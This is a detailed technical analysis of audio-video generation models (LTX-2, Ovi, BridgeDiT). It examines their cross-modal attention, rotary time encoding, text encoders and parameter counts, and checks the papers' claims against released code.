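Unlike LTX-2, the model in *Ovi* (Low, Wang and Katyal, 2025) has video and audio streams of the same size. Each has 30 blocks, a width of 3,072, 24 attention heads of dimension 128, and feed-forward layers that expand to 14,336. The video stream started from the weights of Wan 2.2 5B, an open video model. The audio stream copies that model's design, but Low and colleagues trained it from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of sound. As in LTX-2, the streams exchange information in both directions in every block.

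The same method of counting gives 4.9 billion parameters per stream, or 9.8 billion for both. Low and colleagues report 11 billion in total, which leaves about 1.2 billion for the cross-modal layers. Complete attention layers with four matrices each would need 2.3 billion. The reported size fits much better if each cross-modal layer adds only key and value matrices and reuses the query and output matrices of an existing layer. The number of parameters trained jointly also supports this. Low and colleagues froze all the feed-forward layers during joint training to save memory, which left 5.7 billion parameters to train. Two new matrices per layer would give that total, while four would give 6.8 billion. Reusing matrices means adding fewer parameters to connect the streams, but each token then has to use one query for two kinds of information. LTX-2 has separate queries for the prompt and for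 the other stream.

Low and colleagues give two reasons for the equal design. They argue that it avoids "intermediate projection layers" between the streams, and that it preserves the attention structure each stream learned by itself, which makes joint training more stable. The first reason is a weak objection to LTX-2, which has no extra projection layers either, because the key and value matrices that any attention layer needs can also change the width. Different depths are harder to handle. UniVerse-1, an earlier model that Low and colleagues discuss, joined a video model to a music model with fewer blocks, and its developers had to insert blocks into the music model. LTX-2 avoids this because its streams have equal depth, which doesn't require equal width. The stability argument may well be right, but Low and colleagues didn't train a version with a narrower audio stream to test it.

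Ovi's audio stream is as large as its video stream, so the model uses 4.9 billion parameters for sound, although a five-second clip has only 157 audio tokens. The extra width didn't produce exceptional sound in Low and colleagues' own tests. On a standard speech test, the audio stream alone got 3.5 percent of words wrong, while four specialised speech models ranged from 0.8 to 3.8 percent. This suggests that width wasn't what limited Ovi's sound, though it doesn't show that a narrower stream would have done as well, because the speech models had different training data. Low and colleagues point to the fixed audio VAE, which limits the frequency range and the sense of space.

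The relative sizes of the audio and video streams explain little of any speed difference between LTX-2 and Ovi. HaCohen and colleagues say LTX-2 is faster "thanks to its asymmetric design", and Low and colleagues partly blame Ovi's slowness on its equal streams, but the token counts don't support either explanation. One of Ovi's video tokens covers 32 by 32 pixels over four frames, so a clip of 121 frames at 720 by 720 pixels has about 15,000 video tokens, nearly a hundred for every audio token. Removing the audio stream's own layers altogether would save around 1 percent of the arithmetic. LTX-2 has about half as many video tokens for the same clip but applies well over twice as many weights to each, and by a rough count the two models need similar amounts of arithmetic per step. If LTX-2 is much faster, the reason is probably in the software or the sampling settings.

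### BridgeDiT's four bridges

*Taming Text-to-Sounding Video Generation via Advanced Modality Condition and Interaction* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents BridgeDiT, which connects two pretrained models. One is the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, a silent video model, and the other is Stable Audio Open, which makes sound from text. Only four connections, called bridges, link layers 3, 7, 11 and 15 of the video model to layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of the audio model. Each bridge has cross-attention in both directions, with a width of 1,536. Together, the bridges have on the order of 0.1 billion weights, compared with 2.4 billion in LTX-2's cross-modal layers.

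Guan and colleagues trained the bridges and the last five blocks of each model and left the rest frozen. Training on 1,350 videos took about eight hours on four H100 graphics processors. A university group can afford that, but few such groups could train a system like LTX-2.

The savings come with restrictions. After the fourth bridge, the streams can't exchange information for the rest of the step. The two models also keep the noise schedules they were trained with, so their latents contain different proportions of signal and noise. A quarter of the way from clean data to pure noise, the ratio of signal to noise is 3 to 1 for video and about 2.4 to 1 for audio. BridgeDiT also can't generate speech or music, which Guan and colleagues attribute to a shortage of suitable open models to build on.

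For BridgeDiT, Guan and colleagues compared several ways of joining the streams on 150 test videos from 15 categories, such as hammering and barking. HaCohen and colleagues report no such comparison for LTX-2. The first two measures in the table are statistical distances from real video and real sound, so lower is better. The third, AV-Align, measures timing, and higher is better.

| How the streams exchange information | Video distance | Audio distance | AV-Align |
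|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 828 | 11.90 | 0.205 |
| One joint self-attention over all tokens | 781 | 5.62 | 0.253 |
| Adding features from the other stream | 772 | 5.72 | 0.258 |
| Cross-attention, video to audio only | 813 | 6.21 | 0.268 |
| Cross-attention, audio to video only | 746 | 5.91 | 0.236 |
| Cross-attention in both directions | 766 | 5.34 | 0.275 |

Cross-attention in both directions, which LTX-2 also uses, did best on sound and timing and second best on video. But its lead over the one-way version from video to audio is small for a test of this size (0.275 against 0.268).

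When information flows only from audio to video, the audio stream receives nothing from the picture, yet its distance from real sound falls by about half, from 11.90 in the table's first row to 5.91. Differences in training between the two versions may explain the drop. The first row is therefore a poor baseline for measuring what the exchange adds, and comparisons among the other five rows are safer.

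Guan and colleagues attribute the worse results of joint self-attention to the two models having been trained separately and kept mostly frozen. Their internal representations therefore have little in common, and a joint layer has to map them into a shared space with few trainable weights, while cross-attention only has to translate between them. This explanation is plausible, but it applies less to LTX-2, whose streams train together for a long time, so a joint layer might work just as well there. It would still have a practical drawback, since audio and video tokens would need a common width to be compared.

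HaCohen and colleagues group Ovi and BridgeDiT together as systems that "typically duplicate and combine existing" models, often resulting in "high computational overhead". This description fits neither system well, because Ovi duplicates a design but has a newly trained audio stream, and BridgeDiT's bridges are far smaller than the connections in LTX-2. LTX-2 also extends an existing video model. Of the three, it has by far the largest share of its parameters in the video stream and is the only one whose cross-modal layers have billions of weights.

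### Changes in LTX-2.3

LTX-2.3 has 22 billion parameters according to Lightricks, but the published configuration still has 48 blocks with widths of 4,096 and 2,048. The most visible change inside the blocks is gated attention. For each token, the layer computes one extra number per head and uses it to scale that head's output up or down. Ordinary attention weights add up to one, so a head must return some mixture of values even when none of the tokens is relevant. The gate lets it return almost nothing. This could help the cross-modal layers in particular, because much of what a video shows makes no sound and many sounds have no visible source.

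LTX-2.3 also extends AdaLN to text cross-attention, which lacked it in January. The noise level now scales and shifts both sides of the comparison between tokens and prompt, and a gate controls how much of the result the block adds. The transformer can therefore use the prompt differently when laying out a scene than when finishing the details.

These changes are too small to explain the growth from 19 to 22 billion parameters. The gates add about 0.03 billion and the AdaLN extension about 0.1 billion, so the transformer, counted as before, still has roughly 19 billion. Most of the other 3 billion are probably in the layers that prepare the prompt, in which case "19B" and "22B" don't cover the same parts. The larger version's code moves one of these layers, the projection that adapts the prompt to each stream's width, from the transformer to the text encoder. But in *LTX 2.5*, the transformer's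 file is labeled 22B even though the projection is in a separate file with the encoder. The projection therefore can't explain the difference, at least in that version, and the extra parameters are most likely in the text connectors.

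## How the two streams exchange information and stay in time

Audio-video cross-attention, the third operation in each block, is the only place where the contents of one stream affect the other. The shared prompt gives both streams roughly the same events, but it rarely specifies the moment when a door closes or a mouth opens, so that timing has to come from this layer.

### One pass through the layer

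In the direction from audio to video, the video tokens supply the queries, and the audio tokens supply the keys and values. Let $v_i$ be a video token with 4,096 numbers and $a_j$ an audio token with 2,048. The layer first normalises both and applies AdaLN, as the block does before self-attention, with a separate scale and shift for each stream. Three learned matrices then turn the results, $\tilde v_i$ and $\tilde a_j$, into queries, keys and values with a common width of 2,048:

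$$q_i=W_Q\,\tilde v_i,\qquad k_j=W_K\,\tilde a_j,\qquad z_j=W_Z\,\tilde a_j$$

The layer normalises the queries and keys and splits all three kinds of vector into 32 heads of 64 numbers. In each head it rotates the query by angles that depend on the video token's time $t_i$, and the key by angles that depend on the audio token's time $t_j$. Writing $R_t$ for the rotation that belongs to time $t$, the attention is

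$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big((R_{t_i}q_i)\cdot(R_{t_j}k_j)/\sqrt{64}\big)}{\sum_m \exp\!\big((R_{t_i}q_i)\cdot(R_{t_m}k_m)/\sqrt{64}\big)}$$

Last, an output matrix $W_O$ expands the joined heads to 4,096 numbers, and a gate $g_v$ controls how much of the result the layer adds to the video token:

$$v_i\;\leftarrow\;v_i+g_v\odot W_O\,\text{out}_i$$

In the opposite direction, the audio tokens supply the queries and the video tokens supply the keys and values. This direction has its own matrices, scales, shifts and gate, so a video token gets one scale and shift when it supplies a query and another when it supplies a key and value.

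In the five-second example clip, each video token divides its attention among about 126 audio tokens, while each audio token divides its attention among all 6,144 video tokens. A speaker's mouth may cover only two or three of those video tokens per latent frame.

HaCohen and colleagues describe AdaLN as acting on the queries, keys and values after the projection, but Lightricks' code applies it before. The order matters because the layer normalizes queries and keys after projecting them. If AdaLN doubled every number in a token, normalization would cancel almost all of the effect on the query or key. AdaLN can change which features count when queries and keys are compared, but it can't sharpen attention just by enlarging the queries. The layer doesn't normalize values, so a larger scale does strengthen their contribution.

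### Which noise level controls the exchange

The paper calls this use of AdaLN "cross-modality AdaLN", but Lightricks' descriptions of it contradict each other. HaCohen and colleagues first write that the scales and shifts for one modality depend on "the hidden states of the other", meaning the current contents of its tokens. In their detailed account of the layer, the scales and shifts depend on "the stream's diffusion timestep", and the gate depends on the other modality's timestep (its noise level). Lightricks' LTX-Core documentation also contains both versions, with hidden states in the overview and timesteps further down.

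A gate computed from hidden states could open for a bang and close during silence, but one computed from the other stream's noise level has the same value for every token in the clip at a given step, so it can't respond to individual events.

In Lightricks' code, the scales, shifts and gates all depend on the other stream's noise level, and none of them depends on hidden states. For the gate on the video tokens in block $\ell$, this amounts to

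$$g_v^{(\ell)}=G_v(\sigma_a)+c_v^{(\ell)}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the noise level of the audio, $G_v$ is a small network that all blocks share, and $c_v^{(\ell)}$ is a learned offset for that block. The gate on the audio tokens depends on the video's noise level in the same way.

A mistake in another implementation confirms this for LTX-2.3. Hugging Face's widely used diffusers library has its own version of the model, and its video differed slightly from that of Lightricks' program. yiyi's *[LTX-2.3] Fix cross-attn timestep, audio format, update parity-testing skill* traces the remaining difference to this layer. The library used 2,304 noise levels, one for each video token, where Lightricks' code uses a single number from the audio stream. After this mistake and a few smaller ones were corrected, the two programs produced identical pixels and sound.

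The January model may have worked differently, since the code described here also supports the later 22-billion-parameter models. The diffusers library had made using the other stream's noise level optional, perhaps because the first release used each stream's own noise level.

Which stream's noise level the layer uses matters mainly when the two levels differ. They match when a clip is made from a text prompt alone, because both streams go through the same noise levels together. But if a user supplies a recording and asks for a video to go with it, the audio is clean from the start while the video begins as pure noise. If the program then passes on zero as the audio's noise level, the gate can let in a lot of audio information at the first step. In joint generation, the audio is also pure noise at that step, so a nearly closed gate would make more sense.

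The gated attention that Lightricks added in LTX-2.3 depends on the hidden states of the token that receives the information. It multiplies each head's output by a factor between 0 and 2, so the model could suppress audio information at a video token showing a silent wall and keep it at one showing a moving mouth. The January model has no such control over individual tokens.

### How rotation marks time

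Without some mark of position, attention ignores order. If someone shuffled the audio tokens, every video token would receive exactly the same result. LTX-2 uses rotary positional embedding (RoPE), which treats the numbers in a query or key as pairs and rotates each pair like the hand of a clock. For a pair that turns at speed $\omega$, the rotation at time $t$ is

$$R(\omega t)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega t&-\sin\omega t\\ \sin\omega t&\cos\omega t\end{pmatrix}$$

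Let $q$ be a pair from the query of a token at time $t_q$, and $k$ the matching pair from the key of a token at time $t_k$. Rotating one vector backwards has the same effect on a dot product as rotating the other forwards, so

$$\big(R(\omega t_q)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(\omega t_k)\,k\big)=q\cdot R\big(\omega(t_k-t_q)\big)\,k=|q|\,|k|\cos\!\big(\omega(t_k-t_q)+\varphi\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle from $q$ to $k$ before any rotation. The two times appear only as a difference. A bang and an impact 0.1 seconds apart get the same score at the start of a clip as at the end, provided their contents are the same. The model can therefore learn once what simultaneous events look and sound like, and apply it at every moment.

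A single speed isn't enough. A pair that turns once per second gives the same angle for a difference of 0.1 seconds as for 1.1 seconds, and a very slow pair hardly distinguishes 0.1 from 0.2. The cross-modal layer has 1,024 pairs, and by the formula in the code pair $n$, counting from 0, turns at

$$\omega_n=\frac{\pi}{20}\times10{,}000^{\,n/1023}\ \text{radians per second}$$

The slowest pair needs 40 seconds for a full turn, twice the model's maximum position of 20 seconds, and the fastest needs 4 milliseconds. The published configuration selects an arrangement that gives each head 32 neighbouring speeds:

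| Head | Time for a full turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 to 30 seconds |
| 9 | 4 to 3 seconds |
| 17 | 0.4 to 0.3 seconds |
| 25 | 0.04 to 0.03 seconds |
| 32 | 0.005 to 0.004 seconds |

As a result, the heads differ in how sensitive they are to time even before training. Head 1 can compare events seconds apart with little penalty, while the score in head 17 changes completely within a fifth of a second. It's unclear what the last eight heads contribute, because their pairs rotate more than a full turn between neighbouring audio tokens, which are 0.04 seconds apart, and a rotation of 1.1 turns is indistinguishable from one of 0.1.

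### Positions within and between the streams

LTX-2 applies rotation in three kinds of attention:

| Attention | Position | Rotated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Among video tokens | Time, height and width | 682 for each |
| Among audio tokens | Time | 1,024 |
| Between video and audio | Time | 1,024 |

Between video tokens, the attention score can depend on differences in time, height and width. A head can learn to attend to the same spot one latent frame earlier, or to the area just to its left. Audio tokens get the same rotation angles in self-attention as in the cross-modal layer. Text cross-attention uses no rotation, so the order of the words in a prompt has no built-in connection to the order of events in the clip.

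For rotation to work between the streams, both must measure position on the same time scale. The code therefore gives each token a start and an end in seconds and rotates by the midpoint. If it used token numbers instead, video token 10 and audio token 10 would belong to different moments. The code uses the frame rate to convert video frames to seconds, so the two streams' times still agree at 50 frames per second.

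Rotation by time alone makes it easy for the model to learn attention scores that depend on the time difference between two tokens. The code doesn't limit how far apart the tokens may be, so a video token can attend to any sound in the clip. HaCohen and colleagues therefore put it too strongly when they write that using time alone enforces a focus on "synchronization in time rather than spatial alignment".

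Without spatial positions, all 384 video tokens in a latent frame of the example clip get the same rotation. When two people are in view, the rotation can't distinguish one mouth from the other, so the model has to use the tokens' content to match the voice to a mouth. This could be one reason why the model sometimes gives a line to the wrong character.

Stereo sound is another difficulty, because the noise of a car driving from left to right should move from the left channel to the right. The rotation between the streams does not distinguish a car on the left from one on the right, so the video tokens have to include their horizontal position in their contents. Self-attention gives only their positions relative to each other, but the model could use the edges of the picture to determine their absolute positions. HaCohen and colleagues do not report whether sounds in LTX-2's clips come from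 the correct side.

### A hand clap at 2.00 seconds

Suppose two hands clap 2.00 seconds into a clip at 24 frames per second. Counting from frame 0, they touch in frame 48. Because the first latent frame covers only frame 0, frame 48 is the last of the eight frames in the seventh latent frame. That latent frame runs from 1.708 to 2.042 seconds, and all its tokens have the same time position, 1.875 seconds. The tokens of the next latent frame are at 2.208 seconds. The sound of the clap starts in an audio token that lasts 0.04 seconds and whose midpoint is within 0.02 seconds of the clap.

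Rotation is precise enough to pick the right latent frame. In a head whose pairs turn about once per second, an audio token at 2.00 seconds is 0.125 seconds, or 45 degrees, from the seventh latent frame and 0.208 seconds, or 75 degrees, from the eighth. If the query and keys match perfectly apart from the time difference, and have the average size that normalization gives them, the scores are $8\cos45°\approx5.7$ and $8\cos75°\approx2.1$. After the exponential, a token in the seventh latent frame gets about 36 times the weight of an equally relevant token in the eighth.

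Within the seventh latent frame, however, the rotation does not distinguish earlier video frames from later ones. If the hands met in frame 41 instead of frame 48, almost 0.3 seconds earlier, the video tokens would have the same time positions.

HaCohen and colleagues say that time-based rotation lets the model match visible events to sounds "with sub-frame precision". Whether the positions are that fine depends on what "frame" means:

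| Duration in milliseconds | 24 frames per second | 50 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| One video frame | 41.7 | 20 |
| One latent frame after the first | 333 | 160 |
| One audio token | 40 | 40 |

The claim holds for sound when measured against latent frames. At 24 frames per second, each latent frame spans about eight audio tokens, each with its own time position. The claim only just holds against ordinary video frames at 24 frames per second, and it fails at 50, where one audio token lasts as long as two frames. Video time positions are eight frames apart at any frame rate.

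Finer timing has to be encoded in the tokens' contents. The 128 numbers for each block around the hands must encode that the hands meet in the last of the eight frames, and the video decoder has to turn that into the right sequence of pictures. Each audio token describes four 10-millisecond spectrogram steps, so its contents can place the start of the clap more precisely than its position does.

The cross-modal layer could still use this finer timing, because the angle $\varphi$ in the score formula depends on the contents of the two tokens. In the head that turns once per second, a video token that encodes a late contact could produce a query rotated 45 degrees further than usual. That query would best match a sound 0.125 seconds after the token's midpoint, at 2.00 seconds. A token that encodes an early contact could rotate its query the other way.

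Information can also flow from the audio stream to the video stream. Different heads can give more weight to sounds slightly before or slightly after a video token's midpoint. If the bang arrives mainly through the heads that give more weight to later sounds, the video stream can update its tokens so that the hands meet late in the latent frame.

The design therefore allows synchronization to within a single video frame, but the trained model may not achieve it. HaCohen and colleagues don't report measuring the delay between visible impacts and their sounds. Their evidence on timing comes from viewers who compared whole clips, a method that can't distinguish an error of one frame from an error of three.

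### Lips, footsteps and echoes

The same layer has to handle events with very different timing. With 48 blocks of 32 heads, the model has 1,536 heads in each direction, and each head can learn to match different features over a different range of time.

Matching lip movements to speech requires precise timing and involves only a small area of the picture. At the bus stop, the tokens around the woman's mouth can produce queries that match speech, and the rotation can favour the sounds closest in time. But a speaker's lips close before the sound of a *b* bursts out, so a head that favours sounds slightly after the closure would be more useful than one that favours simultaneous sounds. The same angle $\varphi$ makes such a delay easy to learn.

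Foley also needs precise timing, but the exchange has to carry more than the moment of impact. A footstep on gravel sounds different from one on wood, so the audio tokens need information about the ground and the shoe, which they can get from video tokens near the foot. Audio can also guide the video. Early in denoising, the audio may already contain the beginnings of a regular step while the legs are still blurred, and the video stream can then fit the walk to that rhythm.

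For room acoustics, the exact timing of the visual information matters little. The echo of a clap depends on the walls, which may be in view for the whole clip, so the audio stream can use any latent frame that shows them. The slow heads suit this. In head 1, a time difference of one second rotates the pairs by only 9 to 12 degrees, which barely changes the attention score. The cross-modal layer can supply the information that the room is large and tiled, and self-attention in the audio stream can link the echo to the clap that caused it.

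The design makes this division of labour among heads possible, but HaCohen and colleagues don't identify any heads or blocks that specialise in lip movements, foley or acoustics.

### What the attention maps show

The paper's evidence from inside the layer is a set of attention maps, images that show which areas get the most weight. In one scene, the attention follows a moving car. In another, it shifts from one speaker to a second, then covers both when they talk together. In a close-up of someone speaking, it focuses on the lips.

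These maps support the idea that the layer matches contents as well as times. The rotation between the streams does not include height or width, so it can't keep the attention on the car as the car moves across the screen. The model must recognise the car, or at least the part of the picture that belongs with the sound.

The attention maps are limited evidence because HaCohen and colleagues chose the examples and give no figure for how often the attention lands on the right object or speaker. They also averaged the maps over all heads and blocks, so the maps would look much the same whether a few heads track lips closely or many track them loosely. The video-to-audio maps cover the first third of the denoising steps, while the audio-to-video maps cover the last third. The paper gives no reason for this choice and doesn't show whether the car and the lips stand out equally well in both directions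 throughout denoising.

Attention weights also don't fully show what affects the result. A token with a high weight contributes little if its value vector is small, and every token contributes little when the gate is nearly closed.

Switching off parts of the layer would be a better test. Lightricks' code can skip either direction in selected blocks. The company built this option for guidance, a way to strengthen the link between the streams while sampling, but it could also be used for experiments. Someone could turn off the audio-to-video direction in a few blocks at a time, keep the prompt and random seed the same, and measure how far the lips move out of sync with the voice. ComfyUI Wiki's *ltx2 attention tuner patch* describes an experimental add-on that scales the two directions separately, so users could try a rough version of this test without writing code.

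## How the prompt controls speech, sound and picture

A model that generates speech needs its text encoder to preserve the exact words of a line as well as their meaning. For a silent video model, a prompt for a woman saying "The last one has gone" is almost equivalent to one for her saying "The last one has left", because the lines mean the same thing and only the lip movements on the last word differ. When the video has sound, the wrong word is an obvious mistake.

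The model also has to pronounce the words correctly. Many speech synthesisers first convert text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. LTX-2 has no such step, so it has to learn from examples that "one" and "gone" don't rhyme, and that "read" has two pronunciations. An accent changes many sounds at once, and its description may be far from the spoken line in the prompt. If several people are in view, the model also has to match each line to the right speaker.

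A user can specify speech and sound in detail in the prompt. A sample prompt in *Any chance for a bigger text encoder*, a discussion on LTX-2.5's Hugging Face page, includes "a deep male voice and a satisfied tone", the man's exact lines, and a sniff before he speaks. HaCohen and colleagues used similarly detailed captions for training, with transcripts that identify the speaker, language and accent.

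### Features from every layer of Gemma 3

LTX-2's text encoder is built on Gemma 3 12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters that was trained to predict the next token of a text. LTX-2 runs the prompt through Gemma once and collects the vectors that Gemma's layers compute for each token, without generating any text. Lightricks left Gemma's weights unchanged when it trained LTX-2.

Gemma represents each token as a vector of 3,840 numbers, which its 48 layers revise in turn. This produces 49 vectors per token, including the one that enters the first layer. The connector configuration that Lightricks published also contains the numbers 49 and 3,840.

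The last layer's vectors are used to predict the next token, so a simpler design that used only that layer might lose detail about the current token. At "gone", for example, the last layer mainly has to represent what could follow, such as a closing quotation mark. Vectors from the early layers are still close to the input token.

The early layers of Gemma 3 identify the word or part of a word, and the audio stream has to learn from training clips how it sounds. HaCohen and colleagues write that these layers capture "raw phonetics", which overstates their role, because Gemma 3 learned from text and images, not recordings. Gemma can still help indirectly, since written text contains clues to pronunciation such as rhymes, phonetic spellings and dictionary entries.

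To combine the layers, the program first normalises each one. It subtracts the layer's mean $\mu_\ell$, taken over all tokens and all 3,840 numbers, and divides by a measure of the layer's spread $r_\ell$. Otherwise the layers with the largest numbers would dominate the result. It then joins the 49 vectors for token $i$ end to end, and a learned matrix $W$ reduces them to a single vector $c_i$ of 3,840 numbers:

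$$\bar h_i^{(\ell)}=\frac{h_i^{(\ell)}-\mu_\ell}{r_\ell},\qquad c_i=W\big[\bar h_i^{(0)};\dots;\bar h_i^{(48)}\big]=\sum_{\ell=0}^{48}W_\ell\,\bar h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The joined vector has 49 × 3,840 = 188,160 numbers, so $W$ has

$$188{,}160\times3{,}840\approx722\text{ million weights}$$

A weighted average of the layers would need only 49 weights. $W$ amounts to a separate square matrix $W_\ell$ for every layer, as the sum on the right shows, so it can take the identity of a word from an early layer and the mood of the scene from a later one.

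Lightricks trained $W$ together with LTX-2 during a brief first stage and then froze it for the rest of training. HaCohen and colleagues don't explain why. One benefit is that the vectors for a given caption no longer change, so the company could compute them once and store them. For 1,024 tokens at 16 bits per number, the output of $W$ takes up less than 8 megabytes, compared with 385 for the 49 layers. The disadvantage is that later training can't recover any information $W$ didn't learn to preserve in the first stage, including any details that matter for pronunciation.

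### How the connectors use the whole prompt

Gemma works from left to right, so a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The text connectors, which process the output of $W$, let every token attend to the whole prompt:

$$\text{Gemma: }\ \text{out}_i=\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}\,z_j\qquad\qquad\text{Connector: }\ \text{out}_i=\sum_{j}w_{ij}\,z_j$$

The prompts *A man says, "I read it every day"* and *A man says, "I read it yesterday"* are identical up to and including the word "it". Gemma therefore computes the same 49 vectors for "read" in both, although the word sounds like "reed" in the first and "red" in the second. Using more layers doesn't help, and neither does $W$, since it processes each token separately. In a connector, the vector for "read" can draw on "yesterday".

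The same problem occurs with accents. If a prompt adds "in a Scottish accent" after the woman's line, Gemma's vectors for the spoken words contain no information about the accent. A user could avoid this by naming the accent before the line.

The connector combines "read" and "yesterday" once per prompt. Without it, the audio stream could in principle still combine them, because its tokens can attend to both words, but it would have to repeat that work at every denoising step.

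Each stream has its own connector with two transformer layers. Each layer has 30 attention heads of 128 numbers, for a width of 3,840. Counted the same way as the main transformer, each connector has about 0.35 billion weights. A final projection adapts its output to the width of its stream. Lightricks trained the connectors together with the main transformer. The audio connector can emphasise the quoted words and the accent, while the video connector can emphasise the woman's coat and the camera angle. The video stream still needs the words because they determine how her lips move.

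The finished vectors must also encode word order, because text cross-attention in the main transformer uses no rotation. Gemma and the connectors do mark order by rotation, so they can build each word's position into its vector.

If the woman takes 1.2 seconds to say her five-word line, the line spans 30 audio tokens. The prompt doesn't specify which word belongs to which moment, so the audio stream has to work out the timing. Self-attention among the audio tokens can establish how far the line has progressed, and text cross-attention can then pick out the word at that point in the sentence.

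Having two connectors may contribute to the speaker mix-ups that HaCohen and colleagues report. In a scene with two people, the video connector has to link each line of dialogue to a face, and the audio connector has to link it to a voice. They do this independently, so the cross-attention between the streams has to resolve any mismatch later.

### Thinking tokens

The program pads every prompt to a fixed length, which is 1,024 tokens by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation. A connector then replaces the padding with 128 learned vectors, repeated to fill the space. The paper calls these vectors "thinking tokens", and Lightricks calls them learnable registers in the code. A prompt of 100 tokens leaves 924 positions to fill, so each register appears about seven times, and the copies differ only in position.

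The registers start out the same for every prompt. Inside the connector they gather information from the prompt's tokens, and the main transformer can then attend to them like any other prompt vector. HaCohen and colleagues suggest two uses for them. A register can summarise information from across the prompt, for example that the speaker is a tired woman with a Scottish accent. It can also supply "missing details", such as the hiss of tyres on a wet road when the prompt mentions only rain. The connector involves no randomness, so the same prompt always produces the same details, and any variation between clips made from that prompt has to come from the starting noise.

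Despite the name, no step-by-step reasoning takes place. All 1,024 positions pass through the two layers once, and no text comes out. When a chatbot "thinks", it writes intermediate text in which each token depends on the ones before, and it can write more for a harder problem. HaCohen and colleagues list as limitations that LTX-2 is "without explicit reasoning" and that complex situations depend on outside systems, such as a language model that writes the prompt.

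The paper describes what these text blocks do as "multi-token prediction", which is also misleading. The term normally refers to training a language model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. The connector code outputs a revised vector for every position. It has no vocabulary to choose from and doesn't predict upcoming tokens.

Registers only fill empty positions, so longer prompts get fewer of them. A 1,000-token prompt leaves room for 24. HaCohen and colleagues recommend the registers (thinking tokens) especially for complex prompts, which tend to be long, though few users write close to 1,000 tokens.

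### How good the evidence is

HaCohen and colleagues write that the thinking tokens lead to "significantly improved phonetic accuracy in speech", but they publish no comparison with a version of the model that lacks them. They also report, again without figures, that training $W$ jointly improved overall quality. The studies they cite to support using many layers are about language models and image generation, where pronunciation doesn't matter.

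One could test LTX-2's speech accuracy by generating a few hundred spoken lines, running the sound through speech recognition software and counting the wrong words, as Low and colleagues did for Ovi's audio stream. Comparing LTX-2 with versions that use only Gemma's last layer, or have connectors without registers, would show what each part contributes, but each version would have to be trained separately.

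Without such a test, the case for bidirectional attention is the strongest, because Gemma's vectors for "read" lack the information that determines how the word is pronounced. The case for using all the layers is plausible. The registers have the least support, since the connector's layers would attend in both directions without them.

A problem after the launch of LTX-2.5 is weak evidence that speech depends on the text encoder. Lightricks runs an online service that encodes prompts for people whose computers don't have enough memory for Gemma. In *Regarding the LTX Gemma API Text Encode node*, a user reports that speech didn't follow the prompt when using this service, but encoding on the user's own machine worked. A reply on the company's behalf explains that the service did not yet support the new model's encoder. A mismatched encoder would probably cause problems in any model, though,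 so this doesn't show that LTX-2's design is better than a simpler one.

### Prompt enhancement

LTX models are sensitive to wording. In *Any chance for a bigger text encoder*, the user kabachuha describes a failed LTX-2.5 clip in which cola was supposed to pour out of a car before a bear in a T-shirt got in and crashed it. Another participant got what they called a "decent and accurate result" after small changes to the prompt. The new prompt specified that the bear approaches from the left, opens the front door and climbs into the driver's seat, and that the crash comes after a short drive.

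Prompt enhancement automates this kind of rewriting. When a user switches it on, a language model expands the prompt before the text encoder processes it. In LTX-2 and LTX-2.3, Gemma 3 writes the longer prompt under instructions from Lightricks, and the program then runs that prompt through the same copy of Gemma to collect the vectors. This text generation happens before the connectors and is separate from the thinking tokens.

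When the enhancer rewrites a prompt, it can change the spoken words. LTX advises users of LTX-2.5 to turn enhancement off if they want to keep their exact wording, but Hugging Face's documentation strongly recommends turning it on for that model. The recommended settings prevent the enhancer from repeating any sequence of five tokens. In Hugging Face's software, this rule normally covers the user's prompt as well as the new text. If it does here, the enhancer can't reliably copy a spoken line of five or more tokens, which is about the length of "The last one has gone".

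The enhancer can also override the prompt entirely. One LTX-2.5 user asked for a cartoon cat chasing a blue bird through a kitchen and, with enhancement on, got a realistic person walking through a forest. With it off, the cat, the bird and the kitchen all appeared. A failure that complete may come from a faulty setup.

### Changes in LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5

Lightricks enlarged the text connectors in LTX-2.3. Farbman says this makes results more accurate for prompts with several subjects, spatial relationships or specific stylistic instructions, but gives no measurements. The new connectors have eight layers instead of two and use gated attention, like the main transformer in that version. Their widths now match those of the audio and video streams.

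LTX-2.3 also replaces the single $W$ with separate projection matrices for video and audio, as the list of weights in *Keys missing from connectors* shows. The table's sizes assume that both matrices still combine all 49 layers and that each matrix's output has the same width as its stream.

| Billions of weights | LTX-2 | LTX-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection from Gemma's layers | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| Video connector | 0.35 | 1.61 |
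| Audio connector | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| *Total* | *1.4* | *3.2* |

LTX advertises a "4x larger text connector". The figure is right for the number of layers and roughly right for the size of the video connector, but the two connectors together grew only 2.8 times.

LTX-2.3's main transformer has roughly 19 billion parameters, and the connectors and projection add 3.2 billion, giving the advertised 22 billion. Counted the same way, LTX-2 would have about 20 billion. Without the projection, LTX-2.3 would have only 21 billion, which suggests that the "22B" on LTX-2.5's transformer file includes parameters that are not in that file.

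LTX-2.5 replaces Gemma 3 with a version of Gemma 4 12B that Lightricks fine-tuned. According to the reply in *Regarding the LTX Gemma API Text Encode node*, the company trained this encoder together with the video model, whereas it had kept Gemma 3 frozen. The joint training seems to have started early, since *LTX 2.5 Pre Trained*, the model card for a version from before the final rounds of training, already requires a custom Gemma.

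Fine-tuning could help speech, because Gemma's original training didn't reward it for preserving what an audio model needs. But it also makes the encoder less flexible. In *Is the Gemma4‑12B text encoder just the standard model*, makisekurisu-jp asked about using an ordinary, compressed Gemma 4 to save memory and was told it wouldn't work. The fine-tuned encoder also isn't suited to writing enhanced prompts, so LTX-2.5 needs a second, smaller Gemma 4 for that.

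Kabachuha argues that the encoder should not be trained, because a large language model already has the necessary knowledge and training adds instability. The same user wants a bigger encoder, which would add little time because it runs only once per prompt. The obstacle is memory, since a 12-billion-parameter encoder already takes up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. In January 2026 LTX released add-ons for ComfyUI, a program for building generation workflows, that save an encoded prompt so users can reuse it without reloading Gemma. The finished vectors for both streams take up only about 13 megabytes.

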